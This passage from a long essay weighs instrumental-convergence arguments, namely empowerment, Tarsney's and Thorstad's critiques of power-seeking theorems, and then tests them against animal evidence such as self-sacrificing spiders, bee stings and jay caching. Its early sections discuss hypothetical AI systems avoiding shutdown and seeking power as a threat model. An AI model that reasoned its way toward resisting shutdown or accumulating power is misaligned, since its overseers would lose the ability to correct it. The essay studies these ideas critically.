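Researchers interested in animals and robots had been measuring something similar without reference to rewards. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. They intended it to apply to every species and any combination of sensors and limbs. Their examples include a high-ranking chimpanzee with more choice of mates, a person with money, and a player of the board game Othello with many legal moves.

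Formally, empowerment treats the world as a communication channel from the agent's actions to its own sensors. If *A* is a sequence of *n* actions and *S* is what the agent senses afterwards, then

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

where *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that the actions carry about the later sensation. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions. When every action has a definite result, this is just the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. With no influence it has zero bits, and if it can bring about any of eight states it has three. The machine in the earlier example has zero bits if it shuts down and about 1.58, the logarithm of three, if it stays active.

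Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can move one square at a time or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. When they added a box that the agent can't move, its empowerment fell slightly nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it controls the box's final position as well as its own. If it can't sense the box, being able to push it adds nothing. The agent has the same moves available in all these cases. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) write in *Empowerment* that the quantity depends on both the agent's body and the world around it.

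Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which reduces its empowerment to zero. An agent that tried to keep its empowerment high would therefore avoid predators, even without a separate goal of survival.

An agent built to maximise empowerment wants open options for their own sake. Power is its final goal, so its behaviour is no evidence that agents with other goals would seek power as a means. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that an inclination towards empowerment might help organisms survive, in which case natural selection would favour it. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) goes further, proposing that empowerment may indicate the direction in which an organism's senses and movements tend to evolve. The support comes mostly from abstract scenarios such as grid worlds. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*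 (2014) also cites studies of people performing a control task, who associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when it was high. This is consistent with people liking to be in control, but it doesn't show whether they want control for itself or for what it brings.

Empowerment also doesn't account for the penalty an agent may face for keeping its options open. The machine that stays active has 1.58 bits of empowerment whether the penalty for staying active is 0 or 0.5, but the higher penalty lowers its chance of staying active from 75% to 27%. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not reward, and compares it with the energy that control requires. An animal makes a similar comparison when it gives up some safety for a chance to breed.

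An agent may also take an interest in another agent's options. The simulated agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) can follow an egoistic rule, which maximises their own empowerment, or an altruistic one, which maximises another agent's. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which software that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an opponent, and software that maximised it was helpful.

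### When options cannot be ranked

Tarsney tries to capture what is right in these results without relying on the special features of Markov decision processes. He imagines an agent choosing between two positions, each offering certain gambles. If one position offers every gamble the other does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If one position's range of gambles is wider in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to prefer that position, and will even accept a small risk of something worse to reach it.

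Survival nearly always fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually produce the same future as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, since it takes some idealisation to suppose that money or energy helps with every possible end. He also points out that most real choices close off some possibilities to open others, so neither option offers every possibility the other does.

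In those cases the ranking can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose a lottery will send a diner to one of four restaurants. She can either cross one off the list, leaving equal chances of the other three, or make one restaurant three times as likely as each of the others. A diner who hates one restaurant and likes the others equally should cross it off, because making another more likely would still leave a one in six chance of the one she hates. A diner who likes only one restaurant should make it more likely, which gives her a one in two chance of going there, whereas crossing off another would give her one in three. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both diners' choices. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents about whose goals we know nothing.

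The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It would be tempted to try whatever its goals, unless it already expected to do very well or trying meant sacrificing a great deal. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, like the present human one. There, pursuing power is seriously risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life, so instrumental convergence may predict little about what agents do.

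Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would go along with anything the others suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, so whether an agent has to compete depends on the other agents in its environment.

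### Do the counts predict behaviour?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the proofs establish less than this. An agent that avoids shutdown need not be hostile to anyone, and power in Turner's sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales.

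Thorstad also complains that the models' designers imagine machines clever enough to defeat humanity but describe them with the tools of simple reinforcement learning. Researchers commonly use those tools to explain much of animal cognition, but consider them a badly incomplete account of human thought. Thorstad suggests that an agent that could defeat humanity might also understand why it shouldn't. A defender can answer that, as the orthogonality thesis holds, an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this, but the theorems don't contain that argument.

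His most ingenious objection, which he develops further in his 2026 paper, uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and by the theorem most assignments of rewards favour going in. If shutdown led the machine from the start of this section to ten dream states with independent values instead of one outcome, the machine would stay active only three times in thirteen, or 23% of the time.

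The natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If ten dreams can count as one outcome, then so can the three outcomes available to an active machine, and its chance of staying active falls from 75% to 50%. The reply works for many particular goals. A machine that wants to cure a disease will find every version of Dreamland equally useless, and will value the outside world because it might find the cure there. But to predict this, we need to know roughly what the machine cares about, which the theorems were meant to make unnecessary.

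Thorstad's remaining argument is that the probability of an agent having a goal that favours some act depends on how the agent came by its goals, not on how many possible goals favour the act. Suppose Thorstad can help an old woman across the road or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reshuffled versions of him that would commit a crime, without making him any more dangerous.

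Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but replied that it may be hard to find one that gives no bad incentives. They also state that their results cover only optimal behaviour, although they expect the main conclusions to extend further. Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about aligning AI with human aims. A later theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relies instead on how easily a decision-maker can be redirected by changing its settings. If those changes could aim a system at any of a hundred outcomes, and ninety-nine of them require it to stay active, most settings will keep it active even if it is far from optimal. This is closer to real machines, but the theorem still describes only what most settings do, and training doesn't choose settings at random.

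*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly holds that the theorems show power-seeking can be optimal for an agent that places no value on power itself, but don't show that it is inevitable in trained systems. Tarsney adds that precise odds hardly matter for safety, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent machine would seek power would be alarming enough. That is a good reason for caution, but 50% odds don't help predict what an unfamiliar mind will do.

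## Why do animals protect themselves and gather resources?

Thorstad objected that we can learn little about an agent by counting possible goals unless we know how it came by its actual ones. For animals, we know that natural selection shaped what they pursue. Most animals avoid danger, gather food and learn about their surroundings, much as we would expect from Bostrom's list, because such behaviour left their ancestors with more descendants. Some animals stop eating or help a mate to eat them in situations where feeding or protecting themselves would have left their ancestors with fewer descendants.

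### What a behaviour is for, and what drives it

Biologists can explain the same behaviour in two ways. An evolutionary explanation gives the advantage that made the behaviour spread, and an immediate explanation gives the mechanism that produces it now. Swallows fly south in autumn because those that left before the cold had more surviving young, and also because the shortening days alter their hormones. Both explanations are true, and neither requires a swallow to know that it could die in winter.

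The motive for a behaviour can be completely different from its evolutionary function. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet couples act on it while using contraception. People and other animals act on inherited dispositions, which need not include any goal of surviving or reproducing. An animal can pursue warmth or the safety of its young because it can tell whether it is getting closer to them. Having as many descendants as possible would be a useless goal, since no animal could work out from moment to moment which act would serve it.

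Biologists nevertheless often describe animals as if they had such goals. They might say that a female rat kills malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, or that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's young to be reared instead. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) accepts these descriptions as metaphors for evolutionary explanations, but not as accounts of what goes on in the animal. He argues that a honeybee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for it to literally want this.

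Even behaviour that looks planned can have a simple cause. Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to study the terrain before they take a long detour around an obstacle, losing sight of the prey on the way. Okasha cites experiments showing that the spider chooses its direction at each moment using a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. By following this rule, it takes the most direct route without any plan.

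For a cat, safety is closer to a final goal than to a sub-goal. An animal that sought safety only as a means to another goal should lose interest in it once that goal was out of reach, but a neutered cat still runs from dogs even though it can no longer reproduce. Its fear is a means to reproduction only in the evolutionary sense, in that fear helped its ancestors to raise kittens.

### Treating an organism as one agent

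In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when it is justified to describe evolved organisms as agents with goals, a habit he calls "agential thinking". His main condition is unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. That goal is fitness, roughly the organism's success in leaving descendants. Finding food, keeping warm and attracting mates then count as sub-goals.

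The condition can fail when genes within one body have conflicting interests. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys all sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, which doesn't benefit them, but every remaining sperm carries the X. A biologist who assumed that every trait of the fly served its reproduction would misunderstand why the sperm are destroyed.

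A parasite can also divide an organism's purposes. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm that must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. Each evening an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant still forages normally, so most of its behaviour serves its own survival and reproduction, while the climb serves the fluke's.

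Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. If a single rogue gene were enough to destroy it, hardly any organism would qualify as an agent. If some disunity is acceptable, it is unclear when biologists should treat the genes, rather than the organism, as the agents. This makes the condition less useful for settling disputes, but Okasha needs only approximate unity for his main claim. Most organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes, so most can usefully be treated as agents most of the time.

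The fact that animals eat and protect themselves does not show that different final goals lead to the same sub-goals, as instrumental convergence claims. Agential thinking treats moths, salmon and people as if they pursued food and safety as means to an end, but that end is always to leave descendants, and differs only in whose descendants it favours. The final goals that drive animals in the moment do differ, but they often include food and safety, which are then not merely means to other goals.

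### When survival is not worth the price

An essay published by Human Progress argues against expecting AI systems to want to survive. It describes self-preservation as the central immediate aim that evolution gives organisms and the precondition for everything else, setting aside a few exceptions such as the honeybee's sting. These exceptions deserve more attention, because the same evolutionary reasoning explains why most animals protect themselves and why some don't.

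Pacific salmon live for years in the ocean, swim back to the stream where they hatched, spawn and die. LibreTexts' *Semelparity versus Iteroparity*, a teaching text on species that breed once and species that breed repeatedly, explains that breeding can kill because stress hormones stay high for so long that the immune system fails and the gut bleeds. An animal that held back resources for another breeding season would have less to put into its current young.

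In 1954 the biologist Lamont Cole calculated how fast populations grow, assuming that repeat breeders never die, even when young. Under that assumption, a species that has three young every year grows at the same rate as one that has four young once and then dies. A single extra offspring seemed to make up for the loss of all future breeding, which made it puzzling that animals breed repeatedly.

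Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, solved the puzzle by allowing for deaths. Let *C* be the fraction of young that survive to the next breeding season, when they can breed themselves, and let *P* be the fraction of adults that survive from one season to the next. A parent that has *B* young and tries to live on leaves, on average, *CB* + *P* breeders for the next season, including itself. A parent that has *B*′ young and dies leaves *CB*′. Dying is the better strategy when

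*B*′ − *B* > *P*/*C*

If nobody dies, *P* and *C* are both 1 and the threshold is Cole's single extra offspring. If half the adults survive but only 1% of the young do, the parent needs more than 50 extra young to make up for its death. If a quarter of the young survive instead, it needs more than two. An adult has already survived the dangerous early part of life, so where most young die, many are needed to replace one adult.

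In a stable population, parents whose young have a 1% chance of surviving must already be having 50 a year, and parents whose young have a 25% chance must be having two. To make dying worthwhile, both must double their output, by having 50 more young in the first case and two more in the second. The required multiple is 1/(1 − *P*), which depends only on the survival of adults. If 90% of adults survive each year, a parent that breeds once must have ten times as many young as one that breeds every year has in a year. If only 10% survive, it needs 11% more.

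In *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, Young (1990) tested this reasoning on two giant plants that take an estimated 40 to 60 years to flower. *Lobelia telekii* grows on dry slopes and dies after turning its whole stem and root system into a single flower spike, which can be more than three metres tall. *Lobelia keniensis* grows in wetter ground, produces smaller spikes and flowers repeatedly, with several years between flowerings. Young therefore replaced *P* with the chance that an adult survives from one flowering to the next.

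Young followed plants of the second species for up to eight years and estimated how much more seed they would have to produce to make a single, fatal flowering worthwhile:

| Site | Adults surviving each year | Years between flowerings | Extra seed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetter | 98.8% | 7 to 8 | 13-fold |
| Drier | 98.4% | 14 | 5-fold |
| Very dry | 97.2% | 16 | under 3-fold |

Young compared the two species where their ranges meet and estimated that dying lets a plant produce three to five times as much seed. That is far too little to make dying worthwhile at the wetter site, about enough to break even at the drier one, and probably enough at the very dry site, where *L. telekii* normally grows. The evidence from the very dry site is the weakest, because Young followed only 30 adults there, for three and a half years. But the three sites fall in the order the theory predicts, and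 lobelias have no minds, so survival cannot be a goal for them.

Animals respond to the same pressures. Some guppies in Trinidad live in pools with predators that eat adults, so a fish that delays breeding may never breed. Texas Tech University's *Patterns of reproduction* reports that when guppies were moved from these pools to pools without those predators, they rapidly evolved the life history of guppies that had never faced them. Laboratory experiments produced the same change and showed that it was reversible.

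### The redback's somersault

A male redback spider puts himself in position to be eaten when he mates. Seconds after he begins, he somersaults, placing his abdomen over the female's fangs, and in about 65% of matings she eats him while he is still transferring sperm. Andrade (1996), in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*, found that eaten males mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived. Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the next one. Zimmer (2006) reported that eaten males father twice as many offspring, and that Andrade had replicated her results three times.

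The advantage would matter little to a male that could expect many more mates. In *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders* (2003), Andrade reported that more than 80% of males die without finding even one. If a male that survives mating also has a one-in-five chance of finding another mate, and that chance stays the same after each mating, he can expect 1.25 matings in all. This uses the same formula as for the lobelias, 1/(1 − *P*), with *P* at 0.2. Being eaten doubles his offspring from the first mating, so he clearly does better with that one mating than with the 1.25 he could expect if he survived.

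A rival explanation was that males become sterile after mating once, so dying loses them no future offspring. Andrade answered that sacrifice would benefit males reproductively even if they stayed fertile for life, because the search for a mate is so dangerous. The sterility could have evolved because second matings are rare. Males of some other spider species also give up the ability to mate again. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* describes species in which males amputate one or both of their sexual organs. It also describes a comparison of 157 spider genera and species that linked such damage to cannibalism.

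Not all the evidence agrees with the 1996 findings. In *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance*, Boisseau, Wilder and Barry (2016) presented females with a new male within a week of their first mating. They found no sign that females that had eaten their first mate were less receptive, but the young of these females survived better and grew faster, which may also benefit the father. The longer mating is therefore stronger evidence that sacrifice benefits the male than the female's later reluctance is.

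The male's behaviour is the best evidence that self-preservation depends on circumstances. Redback males also mate with immature females, whose genital openings are still sealed, by piercing the covering with their fangs. Yong (2016), in *How Male Widow Spiders Avoid Being Cannibalized During Sex*, reports that the males almost never offer themselves as food then. A male that mates with an immature female is more likely to fill and plug both of her sperm stores, so he has less to gain from being eaten. Only about 8% of these males find a second mate, but that small chance is still worth keeping. According to *Functional morphology of immature mating in a widow spider*, females attack only males that take up the somersault position, so a male can largely avoid the danger by not doing so.

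Related species fit the pattern too. *Does female control and male mating system predict courtship investment* compares five widow spiders and notes that males of two species keep their abdomens well away from the fangs throughout. Females of these species generally leave the males alone unless hungry. A male disposed to somersault on mature females but not on immature ones would behave the same way without estimating his prospects.

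### The honeybee's sting

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because the barbed sting sticks in the skin and tears out of her body. Unlike the redback, she doesn't gain extra offspring by dying. Her death benefits her relatives, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how selection can favour that. A gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other bodies, so a costly act pays when

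*rB* > *C*

In Hamilton's rule, *C* is the number of offspring the actor gives up (not juvenile survival, as in the earlier formula), *B* is the number its relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of any given gene in the actor. Selection favors dying for a full brother, with *r* at 0.5, only if he gains more than twice as many offspring as the actor would have had.

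A worker bee protects her mother's young, so it is easiest to weight each of them by the chance that it carries a given gene of the worker's. The chance is 0.5 for a son of her own. For a sister, it is 0.25 through their mother, plus 0.5 divided by the number of males the queen mated with, because a male bee passes all his genes to every daughter. If the queen mated with ten males, the total is 0.30.

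Suppose a colony of 20,000 workers will raise ten young queens if it survives, and a worker's sting improves its chance of surviving a raid by one in a thousand. The sting is then worth 0.01 young queens, or 0.003 after weighting by relatedness. Other workers would probably eat any eggs the worker laid, so suppose she has a one in a thousand chance of raising a son, worth 0.0005. Her share of the colony's future work is worth another 0.00015. She gives up a total of 0.00065 to gain 0.003, so selection favours the sting by a factor of more than four.

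If the sting improved the colony's chances by only one in ten thousand, the gain would be 0.0003, and the worker would do better to fly away. This may help explain why honeybees sting readily at the hive but seldom while foraging, when there is no brood nearby to protect. A solitary bee that could expect to raise two young of her own would lose much more by dying, about 1 on the same scale, because a worker can expect far fewer descendants.

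### Stores that animals keep and stores they do without

Many birds and mammals hide food and come back for it later, and at least part of this seemingly purposeful behaviour is inherited. In the 1960s the zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels on liquid food, away from other squirrels and with nothing to dig in. When he gave them nuts, they carried them to a corner, scratched at the bare floor and made the movements of covering them with earth. They did this even though the nuts stayed in plain view, which suggests that they did not understand what burying was for.

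A bird could inherit the urge to store food and still use intelligence in deciding where to hide it. Scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching, and choose places the others can't see. Okasha reports that the researchers who studied them think only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this behavior. Finding out whether any caching bird plans ahead requires experiments designed to test it.

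How much food an animal stores depends on how useful storing has been in its environment. In 2002, Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska, where winters are long and harsh, with others from Colorado. Under the same laboratory conditions, the Alaskan birds stored more food and were better at finding it again.

Birds also carry reserves as fat, which makes them slower to escape. Andrew Gosler and colleagues reported in 1995 that great tits in an English wood became heavier when pesticides wiped out the local sparrowhawks, and lighter again after the hawks returned. The birds presumably had as much use for energy in both periods, but carrying it was more dangerous when there were hawks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does not include this drawback.

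Resources are useful to an organism only if it will live long enough to use them, and some animals stop acquiring them. Adult male widow spiders don't eat, and search for a mate on the energy left from their youth. Hunting would presumably bring them little, since most will soon die. The dying lobelia likewise uses up everything it has accumulated over half a century.

### What a brain has to earn

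Cognitive enhancement is the item on Bostrom's list that most animals seem not to pursue. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and energy that an animal uses for thinking can't go to growth or young.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues measured this trade-off directly in 2013 by breeding guppies for brain size. After two generations, fish from the large-brained lines had brains about 9% bigger, relative to body size, than fish from the small-brained lines. The large-brained females did better on a test of telling different numbers of symbols apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood. The experimenters chose which fish would breed, so the large-brained lines persisted despite these disadvantages. In the wild, a larger brain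 would have to bring enough extra food, safety or matings to make up for them.

A larger brain sometimes helps an animal survive, but the benefit can differ between the sexes of one species. In a later experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues put guppies from the large-brained and small-brained lines into artificial streams with a predatory fish. Large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones. Brain size made no difference to the males' survival, possibly because their bright colours made them easy to find regardless of their intelligence.

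Bostrom's own example of an animal that gives up intelligence is the sea squirt, but it is only partly accurate. The larva resembles a tadpole and, in the best-studied species, has fewer than 200 neurons in its central nervous system. After attaching itself to a surface, it breaks down its tail and much of this nervous system, including the organs that sense light and gravity. But it also builds a new brain suited to staying in one place, which the adult uses to control its feeding and to contract when something disturbs it. This change is a stage of development, like a caterpillar's, rather than a choice the animal makes. The guppies are better evidence for Bostrom's point that the disadvantages of more intelligence can outweigh its benefits.

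### Animals whose goals change

The decision-theoretic case for shared sub-goals is strongest for goal preservation, yet animals' goals routinely change. A young salmon spends years feeding at sea. As it matures, its hormones change, and it stops eating and heads for the river where it will die. This conflicts with the goals it had while feeding, but there is no sign that salmon resist the change. A salmon that kept its earlier goals would live longer but leave no young.

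The Human Progress essay points out that people resist anyone who tries to override their goals for their own advantage. Selection can also explain this. The fluke makes the ant climb the grass for the fluke's benefit, so any inherited trait that helped ants resist would tend to spread. The salmon's change of goals, by contrast, serves its own reproduction. Selection favours keeping or losing a goal depending on which leaves more descendants.

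## Do any animals choose sub-goals by reasoning about means and ends?

A squirrel can bury nuts without any idea of what burying is for. Evidence for instrumental convergence as Bostrom stated it has to come from animals that do something because they know what it leads to and want that result. Psychologists have had a test for this since the early 1980s, and rats often pass it. It is much less clear whether any animal works to meet a need it doesn't yet feel, as people do when they save money.

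### Does the rat press for the food?

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or it may press without expecting anything, because earlier rewards have tied the movement to the sight of the lever. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. The two look the same as long as the food is good.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated habit from means-end reasoning in 1981 by making food unattractive to rats that had learned to press a lever for it. *Investigating habits* describes one of Adams's experiments, in which rats learned the task and later received the food together with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea. Once they disliked the food, they went back to the lever, which no longer produced any. If it had, the unpleasant result of each press would have weakened even a habit. Without the food, a rat could press less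 only by combining two facts it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty. Rats that had trained little beyond learning the task did press less.

Feeling ill or full might also make an animal press less, so experimenters often compare two foods. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice worked for one flavour of a liquid food and got another flavour free elsewhere. Before each test they had 45 minutes to drink one of the two. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, although they drank similar amounts of each.

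Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats that had fallen ill once after tasting a food kept pressing a lever for it unless they had tasted it again away from the lever. Although they knew the lever brought the food, the rats apparently had to discover their new distaste for it before that distaste affected their lever pressing.

Long practice can make a rat's lever pressing insensitive to the value of the food. Adams found that overtrained rats kept pressing for food that had made them ill. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains this finding with a model in which habits are fast, while working out consequences is slow but more accurate. After long practice in a stable setting, working out the consequences rarely changes the decision, so it is no longer worth the time. The overtrained rat then presses out of habit, like the dog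 that stops at the kerb.

However, overtraining doesn't reliably produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. After at least 100 sessions of working for alcohol, rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less when they had just drunk some. Rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* showed the reverse of the usual order, ignoring the change in the food after two or eight sessions but responding to it after 16. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining human volunteers. Some apparent habits may also be errors of method. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The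 evaluation of devaluation* that people may keep working for an outcome simply because they still want it, if the experimenter has not made it unattractive enough.

A rat that passes the test treats pressing as a means, much as the woman in the earlier example would stop wanting a train ticket if her sister offered to pick her up. This reasoning is very modest, because the rat learned what the lever does by pressing it and the inference has only one step. Pressing the lever is also a poor example of a convergent sub-goal, because it is useful only to an animal that wants what this lever delivers. Convergent sub-goals such as getting money are useful for many purposes, including some that the agent doesn't have yet.

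### Needs that an animal does not yet have

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a future need that they don't currently feel. Thom and Clayton (2015) explain in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* that researchers have treated evidence against this hypothesis as the gold standard for showing that animals plan. The idea is that someone who imagines a future situation can feel some of the desires that go with it and act on them now. An animal that couldn't do this would not prepare for tomorrow's hunger while it was full, unless it had inherited the habit of hoarding.

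The hypothesis is compatible with planning for a need the animal already feels. Thom and Clayton discuss a study that followed five wild female chimpanzees for 275 days. It found that they set out earlier when their breakfast fruit was one that other species might eat first. They could have done this because they were already hungry.

If the hypothesis is true, animals can still pursue means to what they want now. But they will have little reason to accumulate anything beyond that, unless selection or training has given them one.

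### Breakfast for jays

The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from California scrub-jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues kept each jay in one of two compartments on six consecutive mornings. In one it always found breakfast, and in the other it got no food for the first two hours. On the sixth evening the jays could store food in both compartments for the first time. The eight birds hid an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review. In a second experiment the two compartments offered different foods for breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each compartment the food it lacked.

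Sérgio Correia and colleagues tested the same species in the same year. A bird that has eaten its fill of one food still wants others, so they fed the jays one food before storing and a different one before retrieval. At retrieval, the jays would then want the food they had been full of when storing. On the first trial, the birds stored less of the food they had just eaten, but on the second and third they switched to storing the food they would want at retrieval.

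In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) explain how the jays could have done all this without planning. When one of Correia's birds retrieved a food it wanted, it may have remembered storing that food and become more likely to store it again. This would explain why the birds followed their present appetite on the first trial and switched only afterwards. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis also objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

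Learning at retrieval can't explain Raby's results, because her birds stored food only once. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may simply tend to store a food where they have not found it before. This would spread out their supplies and limit what one thief could take. Amodio and colleagues point out that the two explanations together cover all the jay experiments, though neither does alone.

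They then designed an experiment in which a bird that plans would behave differently from one that spreads its food. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days and found food every second day. A bird that got food on the first day therefore found it twice in the first compartment, once in the second and twice in the third. If the pattern continued, it would be in the first compartment without food on the tenth day. A planner should store most in the first compartment, and a bird that spreads its food should store most in the second.

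The six jays that completed this test followed neither pattern consistently. Storing food equally in all three compartments explained their behaviour best, with a probability of 72%, compared with 16% for spreading food to make up for past shortages and less than 1% for planning. Results from an earlier version with two kinds of food also favoured equal storing. However, these birds may not have learned where food would be missing, because they had only nine visits of 15 minutes each, while Raby's had two-hour sessions in the mornings and a much simpler pattern to learn.

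A team at Western University in Canada repeated Raby's procedure with six Canada jays and found no evidence that the birds planned ahead (*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, 2021). Brea, Clayton and Gerstner suggest in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) that six birds may have been too few to show an effect. They simulated 28 published experiments on birds that store food. When they used the same number of birds as the original experiments, only about half of the simulations reproduced the most important statistical results. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90% did. Small samples are also a reason to be careful with the positive results, since Raby had only eight birds.

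The simulated birds store food without imagining the future. When one is hungry in a place where it could store food, its tendency to store food there slowly increases, which is enough to produce Raby's result. Finding its stores intact strengthens the tendency, and finding them stolen or rotten weakens it. A second set, which planned by replaying past events, matched the real birds no better. This paper concludes that the experiments can be explained without planning. Nicola Clayton, who took part in both of the original scrub-jay studies, is one of its authors.

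### Tools and tokens

Jays have evolved to store food, so researchers also wanted to test animals on tasks for which evolution had not prepared them. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call began with five bonobos and five orangutans. The apes learned to use a tube to get food out of an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tube and three useless objects. They led the ape to a waiting room and brought it back an hour later. If it still had the tube, it could get the food. In later tests the wait lasted 14 hours, or the apes needed a hook instead of a tube. The apes took the right tool more often than the 25% expected by chance.

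The apes might have picked the tool only because it had come before food in training, so Mulcahy and Call ran a control test in which new apes got food for bringing back the hook, without having to use it. These apes brought it back in only two of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the first group had planned. Lind (2018) objects in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that the control also made the link between tool and food harder to learn, because more time passed between picking up the hook and getting the reward. Two of the four apes in the control test never attempted the problem.

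Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens, with at most four in each condition. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token with a person for food. They then chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones before the box or the person reappeared. In two tests, the tray also held a small treat they could eat at once. The table lists the tests in the order the ravens did them.

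| Test | Took the tool | Took the token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 15-minute wait, treat on the tray | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| 17-hour wait | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| Almost no wait, treat on the tray | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise each raven's first trial with the tool and its first with the token. The ravens chose correctly in all eight of these trials and went on to use the object in six. Four of the five birds succeeded in the first task they faced, before they had experienced the wait or earned anything by saving an object. Kabadayi and Osvath also argue that if the objects had become attractive in themselves, the length of the wait would not have affected how often the ravens chose them over the treat.

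Lind explains the same results with a learning rule in which an object takes on some of the value of whatever follows it. If *w* is the learned value of an object, it changes after each experience by

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

where *u*′ is the inborn value of what comes next, *w*′ is the learned value of what comes next, and α is the speed of learning. A similar rule sets the value of each action. Lind sets α at 0.2, the value of the good food at 6 and the value of the treat at 2. In the simplest case, where the food follows the token directly, the token's value rises from 0 to 1.2 after one exchange and 2.16 after two, which is already more than the treat. After 35 exchanges, the number the ravens had in training, it is almost 6. A bird with these values would save the token on the very first trial and usually ignore the treat, without any thought of a later exchange.

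Lind's simulations also reproduce the perfect scores in the last test, because every correct choice in that test led to food at once. But the fit is only approximate. When the wait was 15 minutes, the real ravens gave up the token for the treat in about a quarter of trials, while the simulated ones almost never did. The simulated birds were also worse than the real ones at choosing the tool, perhaps because the real ravens had long experience of people and experiments.

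In a 2018 reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inherited predisposition. Lind answers that his simulated birds meet this definition, although they cannot imagine anything. Ravens do plan by this definition, but an animal can meet it without thinking about the future.

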